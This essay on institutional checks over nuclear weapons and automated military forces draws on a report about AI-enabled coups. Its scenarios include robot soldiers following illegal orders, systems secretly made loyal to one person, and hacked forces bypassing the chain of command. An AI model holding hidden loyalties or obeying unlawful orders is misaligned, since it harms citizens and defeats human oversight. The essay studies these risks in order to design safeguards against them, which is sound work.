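Nobody in this debate wants a president to wait for a vote while nuclear missiles are on their way. Stone argued that there would be time for a vote before first use in a conventional war, because no such war would be lost within minutes and the weapons in Europe would take hours to release anyway. Frye pointed out that the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. These are strong arguments that there would sometimes be time, but they do not cover every case. Blair, for example, worried about a country like North Korea preparing a nuclear strike that seemed certain to go ahead.

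Stone also thought that the committee's approval could serve as a warning, like drawing a revolver from a holster. Arms Control Wonk (2017) argues instead that a weaker nuclear power might see a vote in Washington as the prelude to an attack and decide that it had to act first. This danger seems greater with a country that has a small arsenal and may fear losing all of it than it was with the Soviet Union. Meeting in secret would reduce the danger, and Frye cited the congressional intelligence committees as evidence that legislators could handle such secrets.

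Even with a veto, Congress might not refuse the president. Arms Control Wonk notes that Congress has backed the executive every time it was asked for war powers. That record may overstate its compliance, because presidents who expected to lose a vote could have avoided asking. A rule requiring presidents to ask would test whether Congress is as compliant as its record suggests.

Feaver told the Senate that tighter control also tempts subordinates to find "work-arounds" that their superiors may not know about. Thor launch officers had made a game of finding ways around their two keys.

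### Coups with few human supporters

A second key over nuclear weapons would mainly protect people from a disastrous war. A domestic key over an automated force would also have to protect them from their own government, because armed robots could seize a parliament building and nuclear weapons are of little use for that.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts by observing that even dictators need other people. If AI that obeys one person replaces those people, that person no longer has to win their support. The force need not be large, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because their leaders could keep other units from intervening.

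In one of the report's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers train them to follow both him and the law without making clear which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. In other scenarios, a developer secretly makes the systems loyal to someone else, or a small group hacks them.

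The report recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to put different groups of weapons under different officers, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let a large force act together but require several people to approve its orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court veto. The report also proposes a human-controlled off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home and having human soldiers deal with any human insurrection.

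The scenarios in "AI-Enabled Coups" are hypothetical, and mature democracies have seen very few attempted coups, so nobody can estimate the danger with much confidence. The paper, published in April 2025, also said that the danger depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. But military automation has moved quickly since then, and work on a safeguard that takes years to build has to start before the threat is certain.

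A more practical criticism is that the person these rules restrain may be able to change them. The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but argues that some would-be plotters are opportunists who would give up if the first step were difficult. It also argues that safeguards outside the leader's control would survive, such as an AI company's terms of service, which a government cannot rewrite alone. Ten months later, however, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use, and a government that objects to one company's terms can look for another supplier.

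Requiring several approvals also does not protect against hacking or a hidden loyalty, because in both cases the force ignores its proper chain of command. A lock outside the AI, such as a fuse that checks signatures, would help more.

### What another branch's key should cover

The proposals for a second nuclear key cover one rare act, but a domestic key over an automated force would have to cover a short list of acts. The following design is inferred from the nuclear proposals and the coup report.

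Using armed machines against people at home should be first on the list. Another branch's veto is most valuable there, and delay does the least harm, since human police and soldiers could still respond to a riot or a terrorist attack. The key should also cover the start of a campaign abroad, though not the interception of incoming missiles, and any change to who may command the force or to the key itself. Otherwise, a leader could reprogram the force and then use it without the other branch's consent.

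Congress would have a better constitutional claim to the first item than to a veto over nuclear weapons. The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to provide for calling out the militia to suppress insurrections. The steel mills case, which gave the courts their test, also concerned a domestic action.

The key would have to cover nearly all the armed machines near the capital. If a presidential guard or police unit with a few battalions' worth of machines were exempt, a plotter would use those machines. Forethought's report raises the same concern about civilian robots that someone could quickly turn into weapons.

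| Key-holder | Acts it suits | Time to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of the legislature | Domestic use, campaigns abroad, changes of command | Hours to days | One party can block or approve everything |
| Court | Domestic use, changes of command | Hours, with a judge always on duty | Deference to the leader, or judges the leader chose |
| Independent officer | Checking that an order is authentic and within agreed limits | Minutes | Dismissal or personal pressure |

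The times are rough estimates. A court is poorly suited to approving campaigns abroad, because American judges have often avoided such cases. They have been more willing to rule on what a president does to individuals. The Supreme Court found in *Ex parte Milligan* in 1866 and *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* in 2006 that presidents had exceeded their legal powers over prisoners. But those rulings came after the presidents had acted, whereas a judge with a key would have to decide beforehand, often on evidence the executive had supplied.

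The legislature would also need its own evidence. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned how weak custody was by visiting the bases, and a committee with a key could send inspectors to check that the force could not act without its signature.

### How the key could fail

A leader who can dismiss the key-holder can keep replacing them until one agrees, as with the attorney general. An independent officer should therefore have a fixed term, and the leader should not be able to appoint even a temporary replacement alone. The domestic lock would stay closed while the post was empty, so that a leader could not open it by creating a vacancy.

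The same rule protects the veto if soldiers or robots detain the legislators on the committee, because their silence would count as a refusal. That default would be dangerous for a force defending a border, but a foreign enemy would gain little by keeping armed drones off the streets of the capital. The domestic lock can therefore be much stricter than one shared between allies.

Capture can also be legal and slow. In one of the report's scenarios, the judiciary gives in to pressure and lets a president replace officials with loyal AI. Several key-holders are harder to win over than one. Suppose a leader has a 20% chance of winning over each of three key-holders. If the rule requires any two to consent, the leader has about a 10% chance of getting unlawful consent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If it requires all three, the chance falls below 1%. These figures assume that the key-holders decide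 independently, which is optimistic if one party won the elections that chose the legislators and, through them, the judges and the officer.

Party loyalty causes a different problem in a divided legislature. With Stone's evenly split committee, a united opposition could refuse every request to damage the president. That would usually be tolerable for domestic use, but in a war abroad it might leave the country unable to help an ally, so the full legislature should be able to overrule the committee.

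Nearly every nuclear proposal contains an emergency clause, which is the easiest way around the key. The Markey–Lieu bill lifts its ban once the president determines that an enemy has struck first with nuclear weapons. Stone conceded that a president might claim a need to forestall a nuclear attack abroad as a loophole. A plotter can also create the emergency. In one of the coup report's scenarios, a head of state launches a cyberattack on his own country and blames a foreign power to obtain emergency powers.

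An emergency clause is safest when its trigger can be verified by others and it permits only some uses of the force. If several independent radars detected missiles, for example, the clause could allow the use of air defences without allowing the force to patrol cities. Any wider emergency permission could lapse within hours unless the other branch renewed it. A leader could still do a great deal in those hours, which is a reason to have no emergency clause for domestic use.

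An off-switch would let key-holders stop a force that was already acting unlawfully. It could also help a plotter, who might switch off the loyal units and keep the others running. Any one key-holder could therefore be allowed to stop domestic operations, while switching off the country's defences would require several.

A legislature could most easily demand such a key before paying for the force. In the United States, the constitutional objection is strongest against limits on weapons already in the arsenal, whereas Mulligan thinks Congress can probably restrict nuclear weapons by refusing money to develop or maintain them. Congress could likewise fund only machines whose locks required another branch's signature. Once the machines were in service, a president could veto a bill to add the lock, and 34 senators could sustain the veto.
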